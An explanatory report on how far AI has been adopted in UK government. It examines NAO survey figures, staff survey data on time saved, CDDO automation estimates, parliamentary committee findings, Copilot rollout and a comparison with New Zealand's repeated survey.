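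The 22% is a share of people, while the NAO's 37% is a share of organisations. The two surveys also covered mostly different parts of the public sector, so the Turing survey cannot establish the exact level of personal use in Whitehall. But it makes it likely that staff at some of the 55 bodies with no deployed AI were already using chatbots at work.

The Civil Service People Survey, the government's annual staff survey, is closer to the NAO's subject because it covers civil servants. In 2025 it received 343,961 responses, and 27% of respondents said that AI saved them at least an hour a week. The question was about time saved, so the share who used AI at all was probably higher. But these answers cannot show how much personal use the NAO missed in 2023, because they came two years later, when many departments had introduced their own AI assistants.

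### Whether AI saved time or money

The NAO asked government bodies which benefits they expected from AI but did not measure whether they achieved them. It has no figures for hours saved, errors avoided or money spent on the 74 use cases. Many bodies may not have had good evidence either, since fewer than half of those using AI had risk and quality assurance processes that explicitly covered it.

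The best-known estimate of benefits in the NAO's report, that AI could automate almost a third of civil service tasks, came from separate work by the CDDO, not from the survey. The CDDO counted the tasks it defined as routine, so the estimate depends heavily on that definition.

Suppose an official spends 12 hours of a 37-hour week checking application forms. If the CDDO classed this work as routine, it would add about a third of that official's time to its total. But AI might not save all 12 hours. The forms could be on paper or in an old computer system that AI cannot easily read, and someone might still have to review doubtful cases. The CDDO had not tested how much of this time AI could save, and it accepted that achieving the gains would need more evidence and substantial investment. Its estimate is best understood as a rough measure of how much work might be suitable for automation.

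The government later promoted a larger figure, a saving of £45 billion a year from digitisation. This covers digital technology in general, so it is not an update of the CDDO's estimate. MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee cited it as an example of hype in *Rewiring the state* (2026), and argued that such projections damaged the government's credibility and encouraged officials to believe that over-optimism would be rewarded.

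The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) cited external evidence that the promised productivity gains had not yet produced substantial financial savings for organisations, in government or in business. One reason is that AI may speed up a single step while the work still has to wait for approval. Another is that a few minutes saved here and there rarely add up to a block of time that someone can use for other work.

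If the 27% of staff in the People Survey each saved exactly one hour in a 37-hour week, and nobody else saved any time, the total would be about 0.7% of working time. The true figure is likely to be higher, because some of them will have saved more than an hour and some other staff will have saved a little less. But even if the 27% saved five hours each, the total would be less than 4%. These savings are also people's own estimates, and saved time does not by itself lower a department's spending.

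The People Survey suggests that by 2025 the civil service was still a long way from automating a third of its tasks. This does not prove the CDDO wrong, because it was estimating what AI might do after large-scale adoption.

### What has happened since 2023

The NAO does not appear to have repeated its survey or checked how many of the 50 bodies that expected to deploy a piloted or planned use case within 12 months did so. Its forecast figure therefore records only what bodies expected. The 2026 guide still cites the 2024 report's finding that departments were at an early stage in developing AI strategies.

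Parliament has had to rely on the same data. The Committee of Public Accounts' March 2025 report still used the survey's 70% figure. The committee questioned officials and received written evidence from academics, technology suppliers and charities, but did not carry out a new count.

The committee concluded that there was "little evidence of successful adoption at scale". Its main concern was that government had no systematic way to collect the lessons from its pilots and spread the best tools, a problem the NAO had also reported. DSIT pointed to newer tools from the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, which help civil servants take minutes and analyse consultation responses. It was also piloting an online hub for advice on AI.

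The finding is compatible with large-scale use of AI by individual government bodies. HMRC's assistant, for example, was handling millions of enquiries a year at the time. The committee was looking for evidence of successful adoption across government, and a tool can be heavily used in one organisation without spreading to others.

The committee asked the Cabinet Office to consider having each organisation describe its progress on digital technology and AI in its annual report, which could produce better evidence. HM Land Registry's report for 2025-26, for example, gives the number of people who used one AI tool and an estimate of the work saved. But organisations would probably choose their most successful projects, and the results would be hard to add up unless every organisation reported the same things.

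In January 2026 an MP asked ministers how many AI tools were in live use across central government. Murray replied the next month that departments were deploying "a growing number" of them, according to Parallel Parliament. The answer is consistent with other signs of growth since 2023, but it does not show how fast use has grown or which bodies account for the growth.

The NAO's 2026 guide shows more of what has changed since the survey. It describes Microsoft's Copilot, which drafts documents and summarises meetings, as the main approved AI tool in central government. Many departments had introduced it after formal trials, while a small number had approved ChatGPT Enterprise under strict conditions. The guide also says that suppliers now routinely build AI into ordinary software, where people may use it without noticing.

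The guide does not say how many bodies use each kind of AI. Its examples cover the same eight broad types as the pilots and plans in the 2024 report, and some are of AI that bodies were only considering. The guide therefore cannot show which of the 2023 pilots succeeded.

The spread of built-in AI would also make it difficult to reuse the 2023 survey's definition, which excluded AI that came by default in existing tools. A department that bought Copilot for its staff would presumably count as having deployed AI, while one whose office software gained similar features in an update might not, even if its staff used them just as much. If the NAO counted both, nearly every department might qualify. Asking how many staff use a tool, and for what, would be more informative.

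New Zealand has repeated its survey of AI in public organisations. In 2025, 70 organisations reported 272 use cases, an average of 3.9 each. In 2026, 59 organisations reported 545, an average of 9.2 each.

The change in respondents makes the exact growth rate uncertain. If all 59 organisations in the 2026 survey had also replied in 2025, they would have had at most 272 use cases between them that year, so their total would have at least doubled. If some of the 59 were new, part of the increase may have come from AI they already had in 2025. Organisations may also have become better at finding and recording their AI. A repeat of the UK survey would face the same problems, but the NAO could reduce them by publishing separate results for bodies that answered both times.
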